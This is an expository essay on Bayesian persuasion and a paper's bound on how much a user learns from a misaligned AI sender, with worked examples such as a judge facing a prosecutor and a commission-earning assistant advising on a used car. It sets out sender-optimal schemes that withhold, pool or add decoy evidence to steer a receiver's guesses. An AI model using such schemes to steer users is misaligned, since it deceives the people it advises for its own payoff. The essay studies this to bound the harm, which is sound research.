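# What a decision-maker is guaranteed when a misaligned sender controls the information

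## The sender, the receiver and the benchmarks

People often make decisions using information that someone else has chosen. A judge hears the evidence that a prosecutor gathered, and a person who asks an AI system for advice reads the facts that the system includes in its answer. Whoever chooses the information usually knows more than the decision-maker and may want a different decision from the one that is best for her.

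Economists study such situations under the names Bayesian persuasion and information design. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) set out the standard model, and much of the later work is about what the informed party can gain. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) instead studies how much useful information still reaches a human user when the informed party is an AI system that may withhold or garble evidence to steer the user. The answer depends heavily on what the informed party can do and what the user knows, so it helps to begin with a case small enough to work out by hand.

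### One fact and two parties

A claim is true with probability 0.3. The receiver guesses "yes" or "no" and earns 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. The sender can find out the truth, and earns 1 whenever she guesses "yes", whether or not the claim is true. The sender is misaligned because its objective differs from hers, but it is not hostile, because it gains nothing from her mistakes as such. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom version, the claim is that the defendant is guilty, the receiver is a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and the sender is a prosecutor who wants convictions.

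The unknown fact is the *state*, and 0.3 is the *prior*, the probability that both parties assign to "true" before any evidence arrives. A *signalling scheme* is a rule that fixes, for each state, the probability of each signal the receiver might see. Suppose the scheme produces the signal "yes" whenever the fact is true and in one in seven of the cases where it is false. Then "yes" appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the fact is true is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 after she sees "yes" and 0 after she sees "no". These revised probabilities are her *posteriors*. She follows both signals and is right 90% of the time.

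*Commitment* means that the sender fixes the scheme in advance and the receiver knows it. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica 2019), the sender picks a scheme, the receiver sees it, and only then does chance determine the state and the signal. The sender therefore cannot look at the state first and then choose what to report. In the courtroom, the prosecutor decides which tests to order and which experts to call, and must then report what they find.

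A sender can make a signal less informative by leaving out true evidence (*withholding*) or by adding noise and pooling different states under one signal (*garbling*). The two can have the same effect on a receiver who knows the scheme. For example, a sender might have proof in both true and false cases, show it in six out of seven false cases, and otherwise stay silent. Silence then gives the receiver a posterior of 0.75 that the case is true, the same as the noisy "yes" did. Silence can also fully reveal the truth to her, if the sender stays silent in every true case and shows the proof in every false one.

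Commitment is a strong assumption, though Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that it is weaker than it looks. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone, and schools publish their grading policies. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused. The model also gives the same outcomes if the sender publicly chooses a test, sees the result in private and can then withhold it, provided the receiver can verify any claim the sender makes. An AI assistant fits the model only as far as its disclosure habits are stable and its users have learnt them, and both conditions are demanding.

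Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain than commitment does. This limit applies only to the sender's gain, and the receiver can do worse without commitment than with it.

### The committed sender's best scheme

The sender has no reason to produce anything but "yes" when the fact is true. Its only real choice is the fraction x of false cases in which it produces "yes" as well. The posterior after "yes" is

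0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x),

and the receiver guesses "yes" only if this is at least one half. That requires 0.7x ≤ 0.3, or x ≤ 3/7. The sender goes to the limit. At x = 3/7 the signal "yes" appears 60% of the time and the posterior after it is exactly one half. In the other 40% of cases she sees "no" and knows that the fact is false.

No scheme does better for the sender. The fact must be true in at least half the cases where the receiver guesses "yes", so she can guess "yes" at most twice as often as the fact is true, and twice 30% is 60%. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

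The receiver is right in all of the "no" cases and half of the "yes" cases, which makes 0.4 + 0.3 = 70%. Without an adviser she would always guess "no" and would also be right 70% of the time, but she would miss every true case. With the sender's help she catches every true case but guesses wrongly in three sevenths of the false ones. Both kinds of error lower her payoff equally, so she does equally well with or without the sender. Innocent defendants are worse off with the sender, but their interests do not enter the judge's payoff.

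In the model, she is indifferent at a posterior of one half and then sides with the sender. This assumption barely affects the result. A sender that did not want to rely on it could lower x from 3/7 (about 0.429) to 0.42, and would get "yes" 59.4% of the time while she was right 70.6% of the time. For x from 0 to 3/7, the sender's payoff is 0.3 + 0.7x and hers is 1 − 0.7x. These sum to 1.3, so any increase in how often she says "yes" lowers her accuracy by the same amount.

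The sender's signal reduces the receiver's uncertainty about the fact by about a third, from 0.88 bits to an average of 0.60 bits. However, this reduction gives her no benefit in the decision she faces.

### The benchmarks

Whether 70% is a good result depends on the benchmark. The lowest natural benchmark is the *prior-only utility*, R_0, which is what the receiver expects if she picks the best action using only the prior. In the example, R_0 = 0.7. The highest is the *full-information utility*, which is what she would expect if she saw the state before acting. Here it is 1. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest defining the state as the result of the most informative investigation the sender could carry out. Under that definition, full information means everything the sender could have shown her, which may be much less than the whole truth.

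The *aligned-sender utility* is what the receiver would expect from a sender who shares her objective and faces the same limits on communication. If there are no limits, an aligned sender reveals the state and she gets 1. If the only available channel flips one message in five, an aligned sender still reports the truth, and the receiver's posterior is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, after "yes" and about 0.10 after "no". She follows the message and is right 80% of the time. The channel therefore accounts for the first 20 points of shortfall from full information, and only a result below 80% can be attributed to the sender's motives.

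What she gets against a *hostile sender*, one who wants her to guess wrongly, depends on the rules. If the sender must commit to a scheme that she knows, the sender's best choice is to reveal nothing, and she gets R_0. The mathematics of this case is older than the rest. Kamenica traces it to a group of economists, among them Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, whom the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained from 1966 to 1968. One of their concerns was that American negotiating strategy might reveal the nature of the American arsenal. They modelled the problem as a repeated zero-sum game in which only one of the two sides knows which game they are playing, and the method they developed is now used to solve persuasion problems.

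The *share recovered* puts all these outcomes on one scale:

share recovered = (her expected payoff − R_0) / (full-information utility − R_0).

The share is 0 when the receiver does only as well as she would have alone, 1 when she does as well as if she had seen the state, and negative when she would have done better alone. It has no meaning if the state makes no difference to her decision. Yachbes and Tardos instead report her payoff divided by R_0. The two measures can give different impressions because adding a constant to every payoff changes the ratio but not the share. If the receiver gets an extra 10 for taking part, full information improves her payoff by under 3% instead of 43%.

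| Who chooses the signal | How often she guesses "yes" | How often she is right | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| Hostile sender, committed | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| Sender who wants "yes", committed | 60% | 70% | 0 |
| Aligned sender, channel flips one message in five | 38% | 80% | 1/3 |
| Aligned sender, no limits | 30% | 100% | 1 |

The sender who only wants "yes" leaves her no better off than the hostile one. Misalignment does not always do this much harm, and another example in Kamenica and Gentzkow shows what the harm depends on. A politician wants to set a policy equal to some unknown best value. A lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of that best value, with weight w, and a fixed extreme target, with weight 1 − w. Each loses the square of the distance between the policy and their ideal. The politician chooses her posterior mean, so the lobbyist's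 expected payoff is a constant plus (2w − 1) times the average of the squared posterior mean. More information spreads out the posterior means and raises that average. So if w is above one half, the lobbyist reveals everything and the share recovered is 1, and if w is below one half, it reveals nothing and the share is 0.

The extremity of the lobbyist's fixed target makes no difference, because the politician's posterior means average to her prior mean under any scheme. The lobbyist therefore cannot shift the average policy and has no reason to distort the evidence to try to do so. What matters is how strongly the lobbyist wants the decision to follow the state.

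### Why she never expects less than R_0

In every row of the table, the receiver does at least as well as she would without the sender. This holds for any decision problem and any sender, as long as the receiver knows the scheme, updates by Bayes' rule and is free to ignore the signal.

The receiver's expected payoff under the scheme is at least R_0 because she can always ignore the signal. Let a_0 be her best action on the prior, so R_0 is the expected payoff of always taking a_0. After any signal, she picks the action with the highest expected payoff under her posterior. Since a_0 is still available, her choice does at least as well as a_0 given that signal. Averaging over all the signals she might see gives the result.

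For the second argument, let V(p) be her best expected payoff when her probability for "true" is p. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line in p, and V is the highest of these lines at each point, so V is convex, meaning it never bends downwards. In the guessing example, V(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, a V-shaped graph with its lowest point at one half. By Bayes' rule, her posteriors average to the prior. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so her expected payoff is at least V(0.3) = R_0. The same argument works for more than two states, with a list of probabilities in place of p.

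The graph also shows when the receiver can gain from the sender's signals. The sender's best scheme splits the prior of 0.3 into posteriors of 0 and 0.5. V is a straight line between those points, so the receiver's average payoff is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as V at the prior. To benefit, the receiver needs posteriors on both sides of one half, so that different signals make different guesses strictly better. The scheme with x = 1/7 did this, with posteriors of 0 and 0.75. A hostile sender's payoff is V turned upside down. Since V is convex, that payoff is concave, so spreading the receiver's posteriors can lower the sender's payoff but never raise it.

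Philosophers call this result Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that a rational person never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. None of the three arguments requires a sender. The proof takes the scheme as given, so the designer's motives don't affect the result.

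What does enter is a set of four assumptions about the receiver and her situation.

- She knows the scheme. The word "yes" meant a posterior of 0.75 under one scheme above and 0.5 under another, and nothing in the word tells her which. A receiver who takes signals at face value has no such protection.
- Her prior is correct. The proof compares two expectations, and she computes both with her own probabilities. It says something about her actual rate of success only if facts of this sort really are true 30% of the time. She also needs a definite prior to start from. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem does not carry over to people whose probabilities are imprecise, given the plausible existing theories of how such people decide.
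- She updates correctly. This can be relaxed in one direction, as the next paragraph explains.
- The signal informs her without changing the payoffs. Every action she had before must remain open, with the same consequences as before. A bet that becomes void once she has looked at the answer breaks this condition. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* goes as far as to call the theorem false as Good stated it, and takes issue with the presuppositions of his proof.

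*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a receiver who underweights signals, as people sometimes do with advice from algorithms. Her belief is a blend of the prior and the correct posterior, but she still never falls below R_0. If she switches from a_0 to another action, that action must be better under the blended belief. It cannot be better under the prior, where a_0 is best, so it must be better under the correct posterior. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) likewise observes that a person who underreacts may wrongly stick to her original choice but will not wrongly abandon it.

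Overreaction can make the receiver less accurate. Suppose the sender sends "yes" in every true case and in 60% of the false ones. The correct posterior after "yes" is about 0.42, so the receiver should still guess "no". If she moves twice as far from the prior as she should, she reaches 0.53, guesses "yes", and is right only 58% of the time.

Even when all four assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to her average result. In 30% of cases, the sender's best scheme leads her to guess wrong when she would have guessed right alone, and in another 30% it corrects a guess she would have gotten wrong.

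### Why no higher floor holds in general

The decision-maker is not guaranteed even a tenth of the gain that full information would bring. In the one-fact example, full information would add 30 points to her accuracy, and she gains none of them.

This result does not depend on the prior being 0.3. For any prior p below one half, the sender gets "yes" with probability 2p, and the receiver is right with probability 1 − p, which is R_0. If p is one half or more, she guesses "yes" without any information from the sender, so the sender has no reason to reveal anything, and she is right with probability p, which is again R_0. The share recovered is therefore 0 whenever the fact is uncertain, and when p is near one half she forgoes almost 50 points.

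The same thing happens whenever the receiver has two options and the sender always prefers the one she would not choose by default. The sender's best scheme leaves her indifferent each time she takes the sender's preferred option, so she does no better than if she had always kept to her default. Kamenica and Gentzkow find this in a model of a firm that lets consumers try its product. Under the firm's best trial, some consumers learn that the product is not for them, the rest are only just willing to buy, and the firm keeps the entire surplus. With more than two options, the receiver may end up indifferent between two actions that are both better than her default. A sender who controls several facts at once can also leave her with a gain.

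The result also changes if the receiver has a modest source of her own. Suppose she can run an independent check that is right 60% of the time. Without the sender, the check doesn't help her, because even a positive result raises her probability only from 0.3 to 0.39 and she still guesses "no". After the sender says "yes", her probability is 0.5, so any further evidence is enough to decide her guess. Following the check at that point raises her overall accuracy from 70% to 76%.

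If the sender knows about the check in advance, the receiver does better still. To keep her at "yes" even after a negative check, the sender has to raise the posterior behind its "yes" signal to 0.6. That lowers the frequency of "yes" from 60% to 50% and raises her accuracy to 80%, so the share recovered is one third. She then guesses "yes" after every "yes" signal, whatever the check shows, so the whole gain comes from the sender's more honest scheme. However, Kamenica reports work by Matyskova on receivers who can buy extra information after they see the signal, in which the threat of doing so never helps the sender but can leave the receiver better or worse off.

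## One committed sender and many yes-or-no facts

With a single uncertain fact, a committed sender who always wants "yes" leaves the receiver no better off than she would be without the sender. Most requests for advice involve several facts. A buyer might ask an AI assistant whether a used car has a sound engine, honest mileage, a clean accident record and a valid warranty, and an assistant that earns a commission benefits if she believes all four. The facts may also be linked, since a crashed car is less likely to have a sound engine. Yachbes and Tardos ask how much a receiver can learn from such a sender, and their main bound holds however the facts are linked.

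### The bit-guessing model

The state is a string of n bits, x_1 to x_n, where each bit is 1 if a particular fact is true and 0 if it is false. The sender and receiver share a prior over all possible strings. As before, the sender commits to its scheme. It then sees the whole string, while the receiver sees only the signal. The receiver guesses every bit and earns 1 for each correct guess. The sender earns 1 for each guess of 1, right or wrong.

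The decision-maker's payoff is the sum of her payoffs on each bit, so she can treat each bit separately. She guesses 1 if the posterior probability that the bit is 1 is above one half, and 0 if it is below. Her guesses can therefore be inconsistent with each other. Suppose she knows that exactly one of two claims is true and thinks each is equally likely to be the true one. Any pair of guesses then earns her 1 on average, including "yes" to both, which she knows cannot be right.

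A sender could use any signals it liked, such as a page of carefully chosen text, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it loses nothing by sending only recommended guesses that the receiver then follows. Any scheme can be converted to this form by replacing each signal with the guesses it would lead her to make. This merges signals that produce the same guesses. If a bit had a posterior of at least one half under two merged signals, its new posterior is an average of the two, so it is still at least one half and she still has reason to make the same guess.

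A scheme of this kind is *obedient* if the receiver never has a reason to depart from its recommendation. When the scheme recommends 1 for a bit, the probability that the bit is 1, given that recommendation, must be at least one half. When it recommends 0, that probability must be at most one half. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) states the general condition for persuasion problems, which is that no other action may look better to the receiver once she has seen a recommendation.

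The results use four quantities. Write p_i for the prior probability that fact i is true.

- P is the expected number of true facts, the sum of the p_i.
- M is the sum over all facts of the smaller of 1 and 2p_i. This adds up what the sender could get from each fact if it had only that fact to deal with.
- S* is the highest expected payoff that any obedient scheme gives the sender.
- R_max is the highest expected payoff that the receiver gets from any scheme that gives the sender S*.

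The formula for M comes from the one-fact case, where the sender gets "yes" with probability 2p if p is below one half and with certainty otherwise. S* cannot exceed M, because the one-fact limit applies to every bit of a joint scheme. It can be less than M, because a signal that suits the sender on one fact also changes what the receiver believes about the others.

Computing S* exactly means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Its unknowns are the probabilities of each pair of state and recommendation. There are 4,096 pairs for six facts and about a trillion for twenty, so a bound that avoids this computation is useful.

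### Why she gets at most halfway to full information

A receiver who saw the state would get every bit right and earn n. The theorem puts her best outcome under a sender-optimal scheme at no more than halfway between R_0 and n:

R_max ≤ (n + R_0)/2.

The proof starts by rewriting R_0. On her own, she picks the likelier value of each bit and is right with probability p_i or 1 − p_i, whichever is larger. If p_i is below one half, this is 1 − p_i, which equals 1 + p_i − 2p_i. If p_i is one half or more, it is p_i, which equals 1 + p_i − 1. Either way, it is 1 + p_i minus the smaller of 1 and 2p_i. Adding up over all the bits gives

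R_0 = n + P − M.

Now consider what the two parties earn together on one bit. If she guesses 1, the sender earns 1 and she earns x_i, so the total is 1 + x_i. If she guesses 0, the sender earns nothing and she earns 1 − x_i. The total is never more than 1 + x_i, whose expected value is 1 + p_i. Writing R and S for the two expected payoffs under any scheme, and adding up over the bits,

R + S ≤ n + P.

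Under a sender-optimal scheme, S equals S*, so the receiver gets at most n + P − S*. To bound her payoff from above, it is enough to show that the sender can always secure a fairly high payoff.

One scheme works for every prior. The sender draws a decoy string from the prior, independently of the true string, and shows the decision-maker both in random order without saying which is real. The true string is as likely to be x and the decoy y as the other way around, so she must treat each string as equally likely to be the true one. Where the strings agree on a bit, she knows its value. Where they disagree, her posterior is one half, and she follows the recommendation to guess 1. She therefore guesses 0 only when both strings have a 0 there, which happens with probability (1 − p_i)². The sender's expected payoff on the bit is 1 − (1 − p_i)², or 2p_i − p_i².

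This is always at least the average of p_i and the bit's contribution to M. If p_i is at most one half, that average is 3p_i/2, and the scheme beats it by p_i(1/2 − p_i). If p_i is at least one half, the average is (1 + p_i)/2, and the scheme beats it by (1 − p_i)(p_i − 1/2). Neither margin is ever negative, so adding up gives

S* ≥ (M + P)/2.

Putting this into the limit on her payoff,

R_max ≤ n + P − (M + P)/2 = n − (M − P)/2.

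The first identity says that M − P equals n − R_0, so the right-hand side is (n + R_0)/2.

Dividing by R_0 gives R_max/R_0 ≤ 1/2 + n/(2R_0). Without the sender, the decision-maker can guess each bit correctly with probability at least 1/2, so R_0 is at least n/2 and the ratio is at most 3/2, which is the bound in Yachbes and Tardos's abstract.

The proof works for linked facts because the decoy comes from the same prior as the truth. Any link between facts that holds among real cases also holds among the decoys, so the decision-maker cannot spot the decoy by looking for an implausible combination. If the sender always used a string of all 1s as the decoy, she would often have good reason to believe the other string.

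### The pairing scheme on one fact

The claim is true with probability 0.3, and the scheme pairs its truth value with a second draw that is also "true" 30% of the time.

| The two draws | Probability | Her guess | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "true" | 9% | "yes" | 100% |
| One of each | 42% | "yes" | 50% |
| Both "false" | 49% | "no" | 100% |

Under the pairing scheme, the sender gets "yes" 51% of the time, and the decision-maker is right in 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.49 = 79% of cases. The sender's best scheme gets "yes" 60% of the time and leaves her right in 70% of cases, so a sender with only one fact would not use the pairing scheme. The proof uses it to show that the sender can always do at least this well, however the facts are linked.

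The example also shows how loose the bound can be, since the halfway point between 0.7 and 1 is 0.85, while the true R_max is 0.7. The pairing scheme gives a tighter bound. It never leads the receiver to guess 0 when a bit is really 1, so the two payoffs add up to exactly n + P. A sender-optimal scheme gives the sender at least as much as the pairing scheme does, so it can give the receiver no more.

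Let t_i be the probability of the less likely value of bit i. Without the sender, the decision-maker is right about that bit with probability 1 − t_i. The pairing scheme raises this by t_i², and full information would raise it by t_i. Her total gain from a sender-optimal scheme is therefore at most the sum of the t_i², and the share of the full-information gain she recovers is at most the largest t_i. If she asks about ten possible defects, each present with probability 0.1, she gets 9 right on average without help. The halfway bound allows up to 9.5, but the sharper bound allows only 9.1, a gain of 0.1, which is a tenth of what full information would add. This sender is therefore of little use to someone who mainly needs to hear about rare exceptions.

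The same calculation shows that the ratio never reaches 3/2. It could only do so if every t_i were one half, and in that case the sender can stay silent and have her guess 1 on every bit, which leaves her at R_0. Yachbes and Tardos do not determine the smallest valid constant.

### A ceiling on her gain

The 3/2 bound is a limit on what the user can gain, not a promise to her, although the paper's title refers to alignment guarantees. If the sender maximizes its own payoff, hers rises by at most half of what full information would add, and it may not rise at all.

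The decision-maker is still guaranteed at least R_0. In the bit-guessing model, R_0 is at least n/2, so she always gets at least half of the full-information utility. She would get this much even without a sender, because each fact has only two possible answers.

No higher fraction holds for every prior. Suppose the n facts are independent and each is true with probability one half. The sender says nothing, and the decision-maker guesses 1 for every fact and gets about half of them right. This gives the sender its highest possible payoff, so it has no reason to tell her anything.

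The ceiling depends on how well the sender pursues its own objective. A sender that reveals everything gives the decision-maker n, well above the halfway point, because it passes up most of what it could have gained. If the sender's payoff is within d of S*, hers is at most (n + R_0)/2 + d, since the two payoffs still cannot add up to more than n + P.

### When the sender has several best schemes

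R_max is the decision-maker's highest payoff under any sender-optimal scheme. Several schemes may give the sender S*, and it has no reason of its own to choose the one she prefers. How much this matters depends on the true facts that she misses.

The trade-off can be written as an equation. On a bit, the two payoffs add up to 1 + x_i except when the bit is 1 and she guesses 0. In that case they add up to 0 instead of 2, because she loses a correct guess and the sender loses a guess of 1. So for any scheme,

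R = n + P − S − 2 × (expected number of true 1s that she guesses as 0).

The problem determines n and P, and every sender-optimal scheme has the same S, so two such schemes can differ for the receiver only in how many true facts she misses.

For example, suppose there are four claims. Either exactly one of the first three is true or all three are, and these four possibilities are equally likely. The fourth claim is true exactly when the first three are all true. Each of the first three then has probability 1/2 and the fourth has probability 1/4, so R_0 is 3 × 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.25.

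If the sender stays silent, she guesses "yes" to the first three claims and "no" to the fourth, so the sender gets 3 and she gets 2.25. Suppose the sender instead endorses all four claims whenever they are all true and in one third of the other cases. After that signal, the fourth claim has probability 1/2 and each of the others has probability 2/3, so she guesses "yes" to all four. In the remaining cases, exactly one claim is true, and it is among the first three. The sender names it along with one of the two false claims from the first three, chosen at random, and she guesses "yes" to both. The sender gets four "yes" guesses half the time and two the other half, which still averages 3, but she now gets 2.75 on average.

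The sender cannot get more than 3 "yes" guesses on average. Let w be the posterior probability that all four claims are true. The probabilities of the first three claims sum to 1 + 2w. All three can reach one half only if w is at least 1/4, and the fourth can reach one half as well only if w is at least 1/2. The number of "yes" guesses is therefore at most 2 + 4w. Since w averages to its prior value of 1/4 under any scheme, the average number of "yes" guesses is at most 2 + 4(1/4) = 3.

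| Scheme | Sender | Receiver | True claims missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 3 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Endorse all four, or name two | 3 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Reveal when all four are true, otherwise name two | 2.5 | 3.25 | 0 |
| Full information | 1.75 | 4 | 0 |

The first two schemes are both sender-optimal, so R_max is 2.75, which is 22% above R_0 and gives a share recovered of 2/7. But silence is just as good for the sender and leaves her at R_0. If the sender valued a "yes" to the fourth claim at 1.01 and the others at 1, it would strictly prefer the second scheme, whereas at 0.99 for the fourth it would strictly prefer silence. That difference of 0.02 in the sender's objective changes her expected score by half a correct guess.

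According to *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, the persuasion outcome is generically unique, so ties like this arise only in exceptional cases. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) draws a similar conclusion from earlier work: if an indifferent receiver always sides with the sender, every equilibrium gives each action the same probability in each state. The four claims show that such results need exceptions. Ties are likely in the bit-guessing model because the sender values every "yes" equally.

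R_max is the right quantity for an upper bound, because a ceiling on the decision-maker's best sender-optimal outcome also covers all the others. A guarantee depends on her worst sender-optimal outcome, which the example shows can be R_0 even when R_max is well above it. The gap between the best and the worst is at most M − S*, because her outcome always lies between R_0 = n + P − M and n + P − S*. If the sender achieves M, the decision-maker misses no true facts and every sender-optimal scheme leaves her at R_0, so it does not matter how the sender breaks ties.

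A sender who wants "yes" may still let the decision-maker miss a true fact, even though the miss leaves both of them worse off. In the example, silence leads her to reject the fourth claim even when it is true. The sender could avoid this by announcing when all four claims are true. But under silence, each of the first three claims has a probability of one half only because those cases are included. Without them, exactly one of the three is true, and she will accept at most two. The sender would gain one "yes" in a quarter of cases and lose one in the other three quarters, so its payoff would fall from 3 to 2.5.

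An outcome is inefficient if some other way of matching actions to states would leave one party better off and neither worse off. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* studies a related setting, where the sender gets a positive payoff from any "risky" action and nothing from the one "safe" action. It finds that with at least two risky actions, the outcome is generically inefficient over a whole region of priors. Misalignment can therefore deprive the receiver of information that the sender would have been glad for her to act on, if it could have shared that information without weakening its other signals.

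### When the receiver is indifferent

The definition of S* contains a second tie-breaking assumption, that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants, because obedience allows the sender to recommend 1 when the receiver's posterior is exactly one half. With one fact this assumption barely mattered, because the sender could strengthen its "yes" signal slightly.

With linked facts, the sender sometimes has no such option. In the earlier example, exactly one of two claims is true, and each is equally likely to be the true one. If the decision-maker says "yes" to both when indifferent, the sender gets 2 by staying silent and she gets 1, which is R_0. If she instead says "no" whenever she is indifferent, the sender gets nothing by staying silent. Any evidence that raises the probability of one claim above one half pushes the other below it by the same amount, so the sender can get at most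 one "yes". It gets exactly one from every scheme that never leaves her at even odds, including full disclosure. The sender then has no reason to hide anything, and her utility in the best sender-optimal outcome rises from 1 to the full-information utility of 2.

This contrast depends on the receiver being certain that the claims cannot both be true. If there is even a small chance that both are true, and no chance that both are false, then each claim starts with a probability slightly above one half. The sender can then get two "yes" guesses by staying silent, however the receiver breaks ties. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* makes no direct assumption about what an indifferent receiver does, and requires only that she choose a best response.

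A sender can also misjudge the receiver's point of indifference. Pan and colleagues consider a sender who wrongly treats a biased receiver as a perfect Bayesian. In one of their cases, the sender's signals would give a Bayesian a posterior of 0 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2, which implies a prior of 0.1. A receiver who needs at least even odds to say "yes", but gives too little weight to signals, stays below one half even after the stronger signal. She therefore never says "yes", and the sender gains nothing from its scheme. Pan and colleagues note that, in general, such a mistake can leave the receiver better or worse off than she would be with a sender who understood her bias.

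## Linked facts and stricter standards of proof

When a committed sender uses its best scheme, the receiver gains at most M − S*, where M is what the sender could get from each fact alone and S* is what it actually gets. She therefore gains only if the sender gets less than M, which can happen because the facts are linked or because she refuses to act on weak evidence.

### Independent facts

Suppose three independent claims are true with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. On her own, the decision-maker guesses "no", "no" and "yes", and expects 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.9 right answers out of 3.

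The sender can treat each claim as a separate one-fact problem.

| Probability that the claim is true | Endorsed when true | Endorsed when false | How often she guesses "yes" | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | always | 3 times in 7 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.4 | always | 2 times in 3 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.6 | always | always | 100% | 60% |

An endorsement of either of the first two claims leaves her at exactly even odds, so she follows it. The claims are independent and the sender randomises separately for each, so a recommendation on one claim does not change her beliefs about the others. The sender gets 0.6 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.4, which is M, and she gets 1.9, which is R_0.

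Yachbes and Tardos prove that this works for any number of independent facts. S* then equals M, so every sender-optimal scheme leaves her at exactly R_0, and asking this kind of sender a hundred unrelated questions is no better than asking it the same question a hundred times. In this example, the halfway bound would have allowed her 2.45.

### Nearly independent facts

Real facts are rarely quite independent. Let μ be the actual prior, and let π be the prior in which each fact has the same probability as under μ but the facts are independent. Yachbes and Tardos call for a number η between 0 and 1 such that, for every string x,

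μ(x) ≥ (1 − η)π(x).

If this holds, μ is a mixture of π, with weight 1 − η, and some leftover distribution H, with weight η. When the sender sees x, it computes the probability that x came from the independent part, π, which is (1 − η)π(x)/μ(x). With that probability it uses the claim-by-claim scheme above, and otherwise it uses any scheme that would be obedient if H were the prior.

The receiver would follow the recommendations even if she knew which part the string had come from. Not knowing only averages posteriors that lie on the same side of one half, so she still follows them. The sender gets at least (1 − η)M, its shortfall is at most ηM, and therefore

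R_max ≤ R_0 + ηM.

With η = 0.1 and the same three probabilities, she gains at most 0.24, which would take her from 1.9 to 2.14.

Even this bound is too generous, because the proof assumes the sender gets nothing from H. Each fact has the same probability under H as under μ and π, so the decoy scheme from the previous section works on H too. With it, the sender falls short of M by only the sum of the t_i², where t_i is the probability of the less likely value of fact i. The receiver therefore gains at most η times that sum, or 0.1 × (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16) = 0.041. In general, the share recovered is at most η/2.

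But the condition on μ is strict. If two claims cannot both be true, μ gives probability zero to a combination that π allows, so η has to be 1.

Yachbes and Tardos also give a version that uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors assign to any one event. If the distance between μ and π is d, and both give every string a probability of at least δ, her gain is at most 2nd/δ. This bound is weak because δ is small. There are 2^n strings, so δ is at most 1/2^n, and the multiplier on d is at least 768 for six facts. For the three claims, the least likely string has probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.048 under π, so the multiplier is at least 125. Even a distance of 0.01 would then allow a gain of 1.25, more than the 1.1 that full information would add. Converting the distance into the earlier condition gives a better bound. A distance of 0.01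 ensures that η is at most 0.01/0.048, or about 0.21, which limits her gain to about 0.09.

### Six linked facts

The gain is large only when the facts are strongly linked. Yachbes and Tardos construct a prior over six facts in which only six of the 64 possible combinations occur.

| String | Probability |
|---|---|
| 010111 | 0.3 |
| 001000 | 0.2 |
| 111000 | 0.2 |
| 100110 | 0.1 |
| 100101 | 0.1 |
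| 100011 | 0.1 |

The third fact is true with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.5, so R_0 is 5 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 3.1. If the facts were independent, the sender would get 5.8. Here the sender can use the following scheme, which pools two strings under each recommendation.

| Recommended guesses | Strings pooled, with the probability used | Posteriors for facts 1 to 6 | "Yes" guesses | Right guesses, on average |
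|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100111 | 100101 (0.1) and 100110 (0.1) | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 4 | 5 |
| 011111 | 001000 (0.2) and 010111 (0.2) | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 111011 | 100011 (0.1) and 111000 (0.1) | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 5 | 4 |
| 111111 | 010111 (0.1) and 111000 (0.1) | 1/2, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 6 | 3.5 |

The posterior is at least one half wherever the scheme recommends 1, and it is 0 wherever the scheme recommends 0, so she follows every recommendation. The second signal appears 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. The sender's payoff is 0.8 + 2 + 1 + 1.2 = 5, and hers is 1 + 1.4 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.9. She gains 0.8 of the 2.9 that full information would add, so the share recovered is about 28%. The ratio of her payoff to R_0 is 39/31, or about 1.26.

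These numbers give R_max only if no other scheme gets the sender more than 5. A *dual certificate* can prove this, which trying out schemes could never do. It assigns a value to each string and a penalty weight, zero or positive, to each obedience constraint. For every string and every recommendation, the number of recommended "yes" guesses must be no more than the string's assigned value plus the weighted constraint terms. Under an obedient scheme those terms average zero or less, so the sender's payoff cannot exceed the average assigned value. Anyone can check a certificate by going through a finite list of inequalities (here 6 × 64 = 384), without trusting the method that produced it.

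Yachbes and Tardos set the price at 6 for 010111 and 111000, the two strings in which the second fact is true, and at 4 for the other four strings, for an average of 5. Their certificate therefore only requires that the receiver make at most 4 + 2w "yes" guesses when her posterior for the second fact is w, which is easy to check by hand.

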